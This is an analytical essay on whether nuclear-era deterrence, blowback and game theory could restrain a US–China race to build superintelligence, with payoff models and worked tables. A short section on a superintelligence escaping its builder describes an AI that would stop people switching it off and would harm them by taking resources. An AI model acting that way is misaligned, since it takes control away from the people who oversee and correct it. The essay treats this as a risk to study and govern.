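# Deterrence and Threats in Governing Catastrophic AI Risk

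## What deterrence is and what advanced AI adds

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect it to fail or to do them more harm than good. Police forces and tax offices use it every day. The theory took its present shape in the 1950s and 1960s, when American and Soviet leaders each acquired the power to destroy the other's country and had to work out what they could achieve with it. An AI system far more capable than today's might cause a catastrophe, which might also harm the country that built it. Some strategists hope that states could deter one another from reckless AI development much as they have deterred one another from nuclear war. Whether they could depends on the details of how deterrence works, most of which come from the nuclear case.

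### Deterrence and its neighbours

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes deterrence, a threat meant to keep an adversary from starting something, from compellence, a threat meant to make him do something. They differ in timing and in who has to move first. A driver who parks across a road is practicing deterrence. He can wait, and whoever comes along decides whether to collide. A driver who wants to make the parked car move has a harder job, because he must drive too fast to stop while still leaving the other driver time to get out of the way. Compellence therefore needs a deadline. It also raises questions of degree that deterrence mostly avoids, because an adversary told to "go back" needs to know how far, while "stop where you are" is already clear.

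Deterrence is harder to distinguish from compellence when the adversary is already doing the thing one wants stopped. Schelling notes that threats against a continuing overflight or blockade resemble compellence in some ways, because the adversary must change course. Companies in the United States and China are already building more capable AI systems each year. Demanding that they never pass some future point is more or less deterrence, while demanding that they halt present work is closer to compellence and harder to enforce by threat. *Credible Commitments* offers the rule of thumb that threats suit deterrence, while compellence usually works better with a promise, such as investment in North Korea in return for dismantling its nuclear programme.

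Defence uses force to defeat or blunt an attack that is under way, whereas deterrence succeeds only if the attack never comes. The two can merge, as when an army resists an invader it cannot beat, simply to show him that his losses will outweigh what he gains by conquest. But Schelling points out that this second chance to deter exists only when the aggression takes time; if the act is done once and for all, a failure of deterrence is complete and final.

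Persuasion, in the ordinary sense, changes what an actor wants or believes about the act itself, and it requires no threat. A scientist who convinces a minister that a planned system will escape its operators has used persuasion, whereas a rival government that promises to bomb the data centre if the project goes ahead has made a deterrent threat.

### Punishment, denial and the conditions of a threat

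Gary Schaub (2009), who studies theories of coercion, treats deterrence as a comparison of expected values: the threat must push the value of defiance below the value of compliance. In symbols, let the act succeed with probability *p* and bring a gain *G*, let the deterrer inflict a cost *C* with probability *q*, and let compliance be worth *V*. The actor holds back if

*pG* − *qC* < *V*.

Deterrence by denial works on the first term, by making the act unlikely to succeed or less rewarding if it does, while deterrence by punishment works on the second, by threatening to harm the actor afterwards. Suppose an act has a 60 per cent chance of success and is worth 100 to the actor if it succeeds, punishment is worth −200, and compliance is worth nothing. If the actor puts the chance of punishment at 25 per cent, defiance is worth 60 − 50 = 10 and the actor goes ahead. If that chance rises to 35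 per cent, defiance is worth 60 − 70 = −10 and the actor complies. Defences that cut the chance of success to 40 per cent would have the same effect, even if the chance of punishment stayed at 25 per cent.

A threat of either kind has to meet several conditions. The target must know what the deterrer forbids, and the deterrer must be able to tell when the target has done it. In Schelling's examples, fishing inside a twelve-mile limit is a plain offence, while support for insurgents is complex, ill defined, and hard to observe or attribute. The deterrer also needs the capability to do what it threatens, and it needs credibility, meaning the target believes it can and will carry the threat out. Schelling observes that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. A threat can be credible even if carrying it out would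 hurt the threatener at least as much as the target, as when a pedestrian stops a truck by walking in front of it.

The last condition, assurance, is the easiest to forget. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the target believes he won't be shot if he stops. If the target in the example above faces the 35 per cent chance of punishment whatever he does, compliance is worth −70 and defiance −10, so the same threat gives him a reason to go ahead. Schelling drew this lesson from surprise attack, where an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to strike, and to do so quickly.

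### Mutual assured destruction

If two nuclear states keep all their missiles in the open, whichever fires first can destroy the other's missiles on the ground and escape retaliation. Both governments know this, so in a crisis each has a motive to fire first, even if neither wants a war. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), a RAND Corporation paper, examines how a modest initial danger might grow as each side's guess about the other's fear adds to its own.

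If both states bury their missiles in concrete or send them to sea in submarines, enough would survive any attack to devastate the attacker. Each state then has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike. Neither gains anything by firing first, because the other would still retaliate, and neither needs to fire early for fear of losing its weapons. Strategists call this condition, in which each power can destroy the other even after being struck first, mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

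In the speech *Mutual Deterrence*, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1967) described the American side of nuclear deterrence. He defined "assured destruction" as a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an aggressor even after a surprise attack, and insisted that it be both real and believed. He said the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers underground, 656 launchers on 41 Polaris submarines, and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and he said 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

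By this logic, each side benefits from the safety of the other's weapons, a consequence that many people found perverse. Schelling (1980) suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that Americans should perhaps not even wish to be the only owners of invulnerable missile submarines, because a Soviet government confident of its own forces would have one less reason to strike first. He also showed that more missiles could mean more stability. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. Against a force of 200, the attacker must fire a little over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. Against 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and against 800, more than 2,400. The larger the forces on both sides, the bigger the lead either would need before a first strike looked safe, and the harder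 it would be to build that lead in secret. Schelling argued that disarmament has to be judged by its effect on the incentive to strike first. He did not offer this as a general case for arms races.

The same reasoning is an argument against defending cities. A state that could shoot down retaliatory missiles would have less to fear from starting a war, and its rival would have to respond. In a *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson in late 1966, McNamara argued that the Soviet Union would answer a heavy American missile defence by enlarging its offensive force, leaving the United States no better off. He still thought a limited system costing about $4 billion might be worth having against a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch.

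Washington and Moscow wrote much of this into the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972), known as the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Each agreed not to build a missile defence of its national territory. Each could keep two local sites with at most 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the negotiators reasoned that limiting defences would reduce the need for new offensive weapons, and that continued vulnerability would deter both sides from attacking first. The United States closed its one site within months of activating it in 1975, and left the treaty in 2002. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that New START, which limited American and Russian strategic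 forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that President Trump has announced a large expansion of missile defence called Golden Dome. With or without treaties, MAD lasts as long as enough weapons can survive a first strike and reach their targets.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Assured destruction gives a government good reason not to launch an all-out attack, but it is much less clear how it could prevent smaller acts of aggression. If Soviet troops had closed the roads to West Berlin, an American president could have responded with nuclear war only by sacrificing American cities, and Soviet leaders knew this. A threat to kill both sides is hard to believe when the person making it will still be free not to carry it out.

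One way to make a threat credible is to give up the choice of whether to carry it out. A general who burns the bridge behind his army shows the enemy that his soldiers will fight, because they can no longer retreat. American soldiers in Europe served a similar purpose as a "trip wire", since an invasion would have drawn them into the fighting at once, whatever the US government then preferred.

Schelling's more original answer was to threaten a risk of disaster instead of the disaster itself. "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" will not convince anyone, but a passenger can make a credible threat by rocking the boat so that it really may tip over. The threat works because the threatener does not fully control the outcome. A government that would never choose nuclear war may still put its bombers on alert or send an armoured column down a disputed road, and war may grow out of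 a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misreading of the other side's intentions. The adversary therefore cannot assume that war will be avoided just because the government would rather not fight.

Schelling calls this brinkmanship, the deliberate creation of a recognisable risk of war that its creator does not completely control. He pictures the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper as one goes down, where a person may slip despite his best efforts and drag down whoever is roped to him. Brinkmanship lets a state reduce a suicidal threat to a risk it can tolerate. If it threatens a one-in-twenty chance of general war and the adversary goes ahead anyway, it still has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding that war.

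When a compellent threat works by creating a risk of disaster, the risk runs from the day the pressure starts, so the adversary must be able to comply soon. In Schelling's example, each week of refusal carries a 1 per cent risk of enormous disaster, which comes to about 41 per cent over a year. Surviving does not prove that the danger was small, just as, Schelling remarks, living through one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

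### The AI side of the question

Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One possible route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and each generation of systems does much of the work of designing the next. This matters strategically because a small lead might widen very quickly. At the end of the process, a state or company might hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals. It might also suffer a loss of control, in which no human or institution can correct or stop an AI system. The hope of dominance and the fear of a rival's dominance are reasons to hurry, but the risk of losing control is a reason not to.

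AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that affect whether threats can work. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, take three differences from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led that of nuclear weapons. AI is digital, whereas nuclear weapons require heavy industrial facilities. AI also changes so fast that the technology may be different by the time diplomats finish negotiating. The second difference is the weakest, since the most advanced AI systems depend on very large data centres. The third is more serious because rapid change makes it harder to state a clear demand. Even so, there are already proposals to adapt nuclear deterrence to AI, including one in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance.

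President Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI wins," and the columnist Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, judges that Beijing believes it is slightly behind and sees no way to ease off without losing. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (September 2026), analysts warned that the two countries might drive all of humanity "off a cliff". Kluth reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the competing AI companies, urges the rivals to slow down voluntarily and give regulators time to catch up, but each must assume the others could cheat.

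Game theorists have two standard models for this kind of situation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other, no matter what the other does. The table below applies this model to AI. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American ranking listed first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
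|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States prefers to race whether China holds back (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). The same is true for China, so both race and get 2, when each could have had 3 if both had held back.

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If neither swerves, they crash.

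| Chicken | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In Chicken, the best reply to a rival who races is to hold back. Each player therefore wants to convince the other that it will keep racing, which is why commitment and brinkmanship matter so much in this game. The payoff tables for Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in how each side ranks two outcomes: losing the race, and a race in which neither side holds back. A government that considers losing to a rival the worst outcome is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it comes to think an unrestrained race would be worse than losing, perhaps because it expects loss of control over AI, it is in Chicken. The two governments may rank these outcomes differently, so one may be in a prisoner's dilemma while the other is in Chicken.

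Kluth thinks Chicken is the better description. He argues that players who repeat the prisoner's dilemma can reach stability, as the superpowers did in the Cold War, but that nothing about AI is stable, and that Chicken allows for events to get out of the players' control. He may well be right about the danger, but Trump's remark treats losing as the worst result, which it is in the prisoner's dilemma but not in Chicken. Kluth would like both powers to see themselves as playing a third game, the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters who stay together catch a stag and one who leaves gets only a rabbit. Joint restraint would then be the best outcome for each power. Neither hunter needs to threaten the other, but each still needs assurance that the other will not leave for the rabbit.

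## Harm that strikes both sides: retaliation and blowback

In the game of Chicken, the collision itself injures a driver who refuses to swerve, without anyone deciding to hurt him. Under mutual assured destruction, an attacker suffers only if the other government fires its remaining weapons after losing its cities. Either prospect might make a leader hold back, but they can fail to do so for different reasons. A superintelligence that escaped its builder would be much more like the collision, because it could harm the builder without any government choosing to retaliate.

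Retaliation is harm a victim chooses to inflict in return for an attack. The victim must still have the means to strike back and must know whom to strike, which is easy after a missile attack and harder after an epidemic. It must also be willing to strike back even when doing so can no longer save anyone. Submarines are meant to preserve the means to retaliate, and trip wires are meant to strengthen the willingness.

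Blowback is harm that an act does to whoever commits it, without anyone retaliating. A man who poisons the village well to kill his neighbour, and then has to drink from it, suffers even if the neighbour is dead, doesn't know who did it or is unwilling to retaliate. The prospect of blowback deters him only if he believes beforehand that the poison will reach him too, and only if he can avoid the harm by abstaining. If someone else is going to poison the well tomorrow, he will be harmed whatever he does.

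Other governments have little control over blowback, so they can't increase it to punish defiance or suspend it to reward compliance. They can supply evidence that the danger is real, but that is persuasion rather than a threat, and an actor who believes them may look for a safer way to do the same thing.

### Nuclear winter

The heat from a firestorm in a city can carry soot into the stratosphere. Soot lower in the air falls or washes out within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere it can stay for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the ground. Robock and Toon (2012), in *Self-assured destruction*, argued that a war between Russia and the United States could cause a nuclear winter even after the cuts planned under New START, so an attack by either side could be suicidal. They also considered a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-size bombs, together about 0.03 per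 cent of the explosive power in the world's arsenals. Temperatures would fall below those of the Little Ice Age. Farm output in parts of the United States and China, which would not be fighting in the war, would drop by about 20 per cent for four years and 10 per cent for a decade.

The astronomer Carl Sagan argued in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) that even if an American first strike prevented almost all retaliation, smoke from the burning cities of the Soviet bloc would spread over American farmland and threaten American survival. The Soviet Union would therefore not need a second-strike capability, at least to deter an attack on that scale.

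Researchers still disagree about how likely this is. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered, traces the chain of causes from the choice of targets through fire, smoke and climate to crops and trade. Its committee found serious gaps in knowledge at every step, and the uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. Researchers don't know well how modern cities or rubble would burn, or how much soot rain would remove before the soot rose high enough to affect the climate. Many older studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer matches the world's stockpiles, and some assumed that a state would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely.

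Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that scientists at universities and civilian laboratories tend to expect severe cooling, while those at Livermore and Los Alamos, which design American nuclear weapons, tend to doubt it. In the 1980s the physicist Edward Teller of Livermore called Sagan a "propagandizer", though his argument was that nobody could know the effects for sure. Ross suspects that institutional interests influence these views, and he may be right. But for deterrence, the scientists' motives matter less than the fact that a government wanting to keep the option of striking first can find well-qualified people to tell it that the danger is unproven.

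The best evidence that fear of nuclear winter restrained anyone comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who said in 2000 that the climate models had been a great stimulus to act against the arms race. But he also had other good reasons to cut weapons, including a failing economy. However, Ross reports that essentially every nuclear state is now modernising or enlarging its arsenal, and that the new American land-based missile, Sentinel, should serve until about 2075. The Defense Department's assessments of nuclear strikes have covered only immediate military effects such as blast and local fallout. Climate effects will not restrain planners who leave them out of their damage estimates. The governments most impressed by the danger helped adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, but they had no nuclear weapons to give up.

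Belief in nuclear winter would also make American promises to defend Europe less credible, which some of its advocates may not want. Those promises rested partly on a threat to use nuclear weapons first, and that threat is harder to believe if such an attack would ruin American harvests even without a Soviet reply.

### Contagious weapons

The mechanism of blowback is much better understood for contagious diseases. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper behind the proposal for mutual sabotage of AI projects, points out that biological agents copy themselves, so a small release can grow into a worldwide calamity. The attacker's own population is at risk unless it has an effective vaccine, or is far enough away and lucky.

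On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological warfare and ordered the disposal of the United States' biological weapons. He said that such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Nixon also had reasons other than fear of blowback. The United States could already retaliate with nuclear weapons, and its armed forces had doubts about how useful biological weapons would be in battle. The biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

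The American biological arsenal consisted mainly of agents such as anthrax and tularaemia, which do not readily pass from one person to another. Its designers feared contagion, so they chose diseases that would mostly stay where they were released, which removed most of the risk of blowback. Much later, the same fear helped to end the programme.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built a far larger programme, which included work on smallpox and plague, both of which are contagious. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people inside the country, yet the programme continued for more than a decade. Soviet officials may have trusted vaccines and the distance to their targets to protect them. The danger of infecting one's own side helped persuade the United States to give up biological weapons, but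 it did not stop the Soviet Union, and it does nothing to restrain terrorists who accept their own deaths.

A more recent example is "mirror bacteria", engineered organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones and which might therefore evade immune defences. Hendrycks and colleagues note that leading researchers have urged a halt to work on them. Restraint is relatively easy here because such bacteria would be very hard to make and no government sees much to gain from them.

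### The Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme form of automatic retaliation in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. He imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, whose only function was to destroy all human life. Its owner would bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer with sensors all over the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set the device off.

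The Doomsday Machine retaliates automatically, even if no president survives the attack and no one is willing to kill for revenge. Its owner in effect creates blowback, because an attack then kills the attacker as surely as poisoning his own well would. As with an ordinary threat, the attacker has to know that the machine exists and what will trigger it.

Kahn judged deterrents by whether they were frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accident and controllable. His hypothetical Doomsday Machine met most of these criteria but failed badly on controllability. If deterrence failed for any reason, the machine would kill too many people too automatically, including its owner and the people of every neutral country. A false alarm caused by a flock of geese or a faulty chip, which an officer might have recognised, would trigger the machine and wipe out humanity.

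No government is known to have built one. The closest was the Soviet "dead hand", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites as a precedent for automating launch decisions. By most later accounts it was only partly automatic. If an attack had killed the leadership, a small crew in a bunker would still have had to send the launch order. The Soviet government kept the system secret throughout the Cold War, so it could hardly have deterred Washington. It may have reassured Soviet leaders that they could wait before responding to a doubtful warning.

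The Doomsday Machine therefore restrained the people who might have built it. They could already deter an attack by threatening ordinary retaliation, and the machine would have made their threat only slightly more credible while adding a chance, however small, of killing everyone by accident. A state that builds a superintelligence to protect itself from its rivals might be making a similar trade, but with much more to gain.

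### A superintelligence that escapes its builder

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call loss of control a "public cost" because it threatens both the developer and the rival. Rendall and colleagues explain that a system might harm people without hating them, for instance by using up resources they need, and that it would have reason to stop them from switching it off, since it could achieve almost none of its goals afterwards. An escaped system could plan, which soot and viruses cannot, but like them it would harm its builder even if no rival government survived, worked out who was to blame or was willing to respond.

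The probability is much less clear than the mechanism. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. Roussel and colleagues use 15 per cent in their own model and acknowledge that the surveys are an uncertain guide. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control "highly likely" if AI systems take over AI research entirely and people let them run at full speed. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

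So far the danger has led to more calls for restraint than actual restraint. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. That same autumn Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

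Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss the danger as science fiction because they have no experience of superintelligence and little concrete evidence about it. Disbelief can't be the whole explanation, because Musk had signed the warning. People who believe in the danger may still build superintelligence if they expect others to, since abstaining would no longer protect them. We can see how much restraint belief produces by itself only in a case without rivals.

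### One builder with no rival

Suppose that only one state is able to build a superintelligence, and that nobody will build one if it abstains. If it builds and keeps control, it wins a prize *G*. If it loses control, it suffers a loss *L*. Let *p* now stand for the chance of losing control, so that the chance of success is 1 − *p*. Abstaining leaves the state where it was, which counts as zero. Building is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average, so the state abstains when

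*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*.

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) shows that the prize must be worth less than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the loss. At *p* = 10 per cent, that multiple is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so the state will gamble if it values the prize at more than a ninth of what it could lose.

| Chance of losing control | The state abstains if the prize is worth less than |
|---|---|
| 3 in a million | about 1/333,000 of the loss |
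| 1 per cent | 1/99 of the loss |
| 10 per cent | 1/9 of the loss |
| 15 per cent | about 1/6 of the loss |
| 50 per cent | the whole of the loss |

*L* is the builder's own loss, so the deaths of foreigners count only if the builder cares about them. A ruler who expects to lose power soon anyway may feel that he has less at stake than his citizens do. Differences in *G* matter just as much. Nixon gave up a weapon that was of little use to a country with nuclear missiles. A government would be giving up much more if it expected superintelligence to cure diseases, enrich its citizens and secure its borders for good, so it would take a correspondingly greater fear to hold it back.

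Disagreement about *p* can lead a state to go ahead even when everyone agrees on the stakes. A state that values the loss at ten times the prize breaks even at *p* = 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Suppose half its experts put the risk at 1 per cent and the other half at 20 per cent. If the state gives both groups equal weight, the average is 10.5 per cent and it should abstain. But if its leader wants the prize and decides that the optimists are the better scientists, *p* falls to 1 per cent and the project goes ahead. A leader could easily find such optimists, since surveyed researchers split roughly evenly over whether the risk of catastrophe is as high as 10 per cent. In nuclear deterrence, a leader who wanted to attack would have had to doubt that hundreds of visible missiles worked, whereas a leader who wants to pursue the AI project need only prefer one set of forecasts to another.

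The difficulty grows if several groups could build, even if none of them cares about beating the others. Suppose the true risk is 15 per cent and building is worthwhile for each group only if the risk is below 9 per cent, so all of them should abstain. Suppose also that each has a one-in-ten chance of underestimating the risk badly enough to go ahead. With one group, the chance that somebody builds is 10 per cent. With five groups erring independently, it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, and with ten it is 65 per cent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic group determines the outcome, and it is more likely than the others to be wrong. Retaliation does not have this weakness, because a victim can strike back even if the attacker never believed it would.

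### Compton's threshold

Hendrycks and colleagues draw a standard for acceptable risk from the Manhattan Project. By their account, after the defeat of Nazi Germany, scientists building the American atomic bomb feared that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what chance of this would be acceptable, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. Calculations suggested that the real risk was lower, so the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI developers to stay near Compton's threshold, but they fear that officials who see falling behind a rival as intolerable would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

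By the formula above, a builder who stops at a three-in-a-million risk of disaster considers the loss about 333,000 times as bad as the prize is good, while one who stops only at 10 per cent considers it nine times as bad. If three countries each took an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 27 per cent.

The story needs some correction. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates Oppenheimer's journey to see Compton to the summer of 1942, almost three years before Germany's defeat. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, also gave the year as 1942 in an interview reproduced in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The date matters because the Americans then believed they were racing Germany to build a bomb. According to the magazine Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer worried about a German bomb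 and decided they had to press ahead with their own while trying to measure the danger.

The number comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, published after a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage, in which Compton would have stopped if the chance were above "approximately three in one million". Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, but Buck's words support Hendrycks and colleagues. But Bethe insisted that she had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition was impossible, so probabilities didn't come into it.

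Bethe had worked on the problem in 1942 and found the reaction incredibly unlikely. Teller and two colleagues explained why in a 1946 report: hot air would always lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could replace it. Wiescher and Langanke are slightly more cautious than Bethe. They point out that nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse at the time of the test, so physicists could not strictly rule ignition out. Measurements at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the 1950s showed that fusion was even less likely than Teller's group had assumed.

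Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending the human race. He may have meant it, but he never had to choose, because the danger disappeared when physicists looked at it closely. There is also no good evidence that fear of the danger restrained the Germans. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of an uncontrolled chain reaction, but Inside Science reports that Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942 for largely logistical reasons.

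AI developers have no equivalent of Bethe's calculation because they can't derive the chance of losing control from known physical laws. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that developers also can't repeatedly test the later stages of self-improving AI at full scale without risking the disaster they want to measure. Even if a government adopted Compton's threshold, no developer could yet show that it had met it.

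## Does a shared catastrophe restrain a race? The formal models

A state with no rival can avoid the disaster by not building the AI system, but a state with a rival can't count on that. If it holds back, the rival may go ahead and either win the prize or lose control of its system, which would bring the disaster on both of them. Game theorists have built similar models of this situation but disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster can restrain the states in it.

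*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of teams that can gain speed by skimping on safety. The danger grows with the hostility between the teams, and it can also grow when they know more about one another's progress. But as Roussel and colleagues point out, a disaster in that model is never worse than complete defeat by a rival. Recent models allow for people who fear extinction more than defeat.

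### A disaster that cancels out

The bleakest result comes from Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, whose latest version dates from May 2026. Two states are in a position to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do. Deploying it costs *I*. With probability π the system works as its makers intended and is worth *V*. The state that deploys first, the leader, keeps a share 1 − *S* of that value, and the follower gets the share *S*. With probability 1 − π the makers lose control, and each state suffers a loss *D*. On average, the two positions are worth:

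Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A state wants to deploy first if leading is worth more than following. The expected loss from the disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other. What remains is (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*, which is positive when

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

Tan calls the right-hand side the preemption threshold. Once AGI is worth more than this threshold, each state tries to deploy before the other. *D* does not appear in the threshold, so making the disaster ten times worse does not change it.

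The algebra works out this way because a state in Tan's model suffers equally whether its own system escapes or its rival's does. If somebody will deploy anyway, the state can't change the danger and can influence only who gets the prize. A state that waits still suffers the full harm of its rival's mistake. This differs from what economists who study investment usually find, which is that uncertainty is a reason to wait because a firm can let its competitors make the expensive mistakes.

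This would explain how someone like Elon Musk could sincerely fear AI and build it anyway.

### The suicide region

A state might also compare deploying with a world in which nobody deploys, which counts as zero. By that standard it should deploy only if the leader's payoff is positive, which requires

*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π).

Tan calls this the survival threshold, and it does rise with *D*. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where a state does better to lead than to follow, even though it expects a loss from leading.

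Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), the system has an 80 per cent chance of working as intended, and deploying it costs 10.

| Cost of the disaster (*D*) | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Width of the suicide region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 500 | 12.5 | 137.5 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 250 |

If AGI is worth 20 and the disaster would mean a loss of 100, leading is worth 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 and following is worth −20, so the state deploys. If the disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, leading is worth −194 and following −200. The state still deploys, because leading is still better by 6.

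The width in the table is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold. (Tan's Proposition 3 subtracts them in the opposite order, which would make the width negative.) A worse disaster increases the width without speeding up the race, because the preemption threshold stays where it was and states deploy no earlier than before. More of the deployments they would have made anyway are now bad bets.

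The preemption threshold depends on the probability of disaster but not on its size, *D*. If the chance of success falls from 80 to 40 per cent, the threshold doubles from 12.5 to 25, because a system that will probably escape will probably not deliver the prize. Tan claims that "warning shots", limited AI accidents that frighten governments, would not slow the race, because they would raise governments' estimates of *D*, which cancels out. But an accident would presumably also lower governments' confidence that the next system will work, which would raise the threshold modestly.

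Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A government that decides against a first strike can expect to survive, so it compares the expected payoff from striking with a payoff of zero. Its threshold is (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where π is now the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before the enemy uses them. With the numbers above, the threshold is 37.5 if the loss from retaliation would be 100, and 262.5 if it would be 1,000. As the enemy's second-strike capability improves, π approaches zero and the threshold rises without limit.

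In the algebra, blowback can deter just as retaliation can. A lone builder facing blowback would compare deploying with a payoff of zero, so a worse disaster would restrain it. Retaliation, meanwhile, would not deter a government that expected missiles to hit its cities whatever it did. Tan's racers lack Schelling's condition of assurance. They can't avoid the harm by holding back, so the prospect of it gives them no reason to do so.

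### A rival who might wait

Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other will certainly deploy. The following extension, which is not in Tan's paper, relaxes that assumption. Let *q* now be the probability that the rival deploys if the state waits. Otherwise nobody deploys and both states get zero. Keep *S* = 0, and suppose that a state deploying now is sure to be first. Waiting is then worth −*q*(1 − π)*D*, and the state deploys only if

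*V* > (*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*) / π.

The disaster now counts in proportion to 1 − *q*, the chance that holding back would actually prevent deployment. At *q* = 1 it vanishes, which is Tan's result. At *q* = 0 the formula is the same as the one for a nuclear first strike. With π = 0.8 and *I* = 10 as before, the thresholds are:

| Chance that the rival deploys if the state waits | Threshold if *D* = 100 | Threshold if *D* = 1,000 |
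|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90 per cent | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50 per cent | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0 per cent | 37.5 | 262.5 |

The cancellation therefore holds only when a state is certain that its rival will deploy. If the state has any doubt, a worse disaster makes it much more cautious. When the disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, even a 10 per cent chance that the rival will wait triples the threshold. A larger loss also raises how confident the state must be that its rival will deploy before it should do the same. If AGI is worth 20 and the loss would be 100, the state should deploy only if it thinks the rival is more than 70 per cent likely to deploy. If the loss would be 1,000, that figure rises to 97 per cent.

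Each state estimates *q* by guessing what its rival will do, while the rival makes the same guess about it. In the example with *D* = 100, both governments wait if they both put *q* at 60 per cent, but both deploy if they put it at 80 per cent, confirming each other's suspicions. Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack has the same structure.

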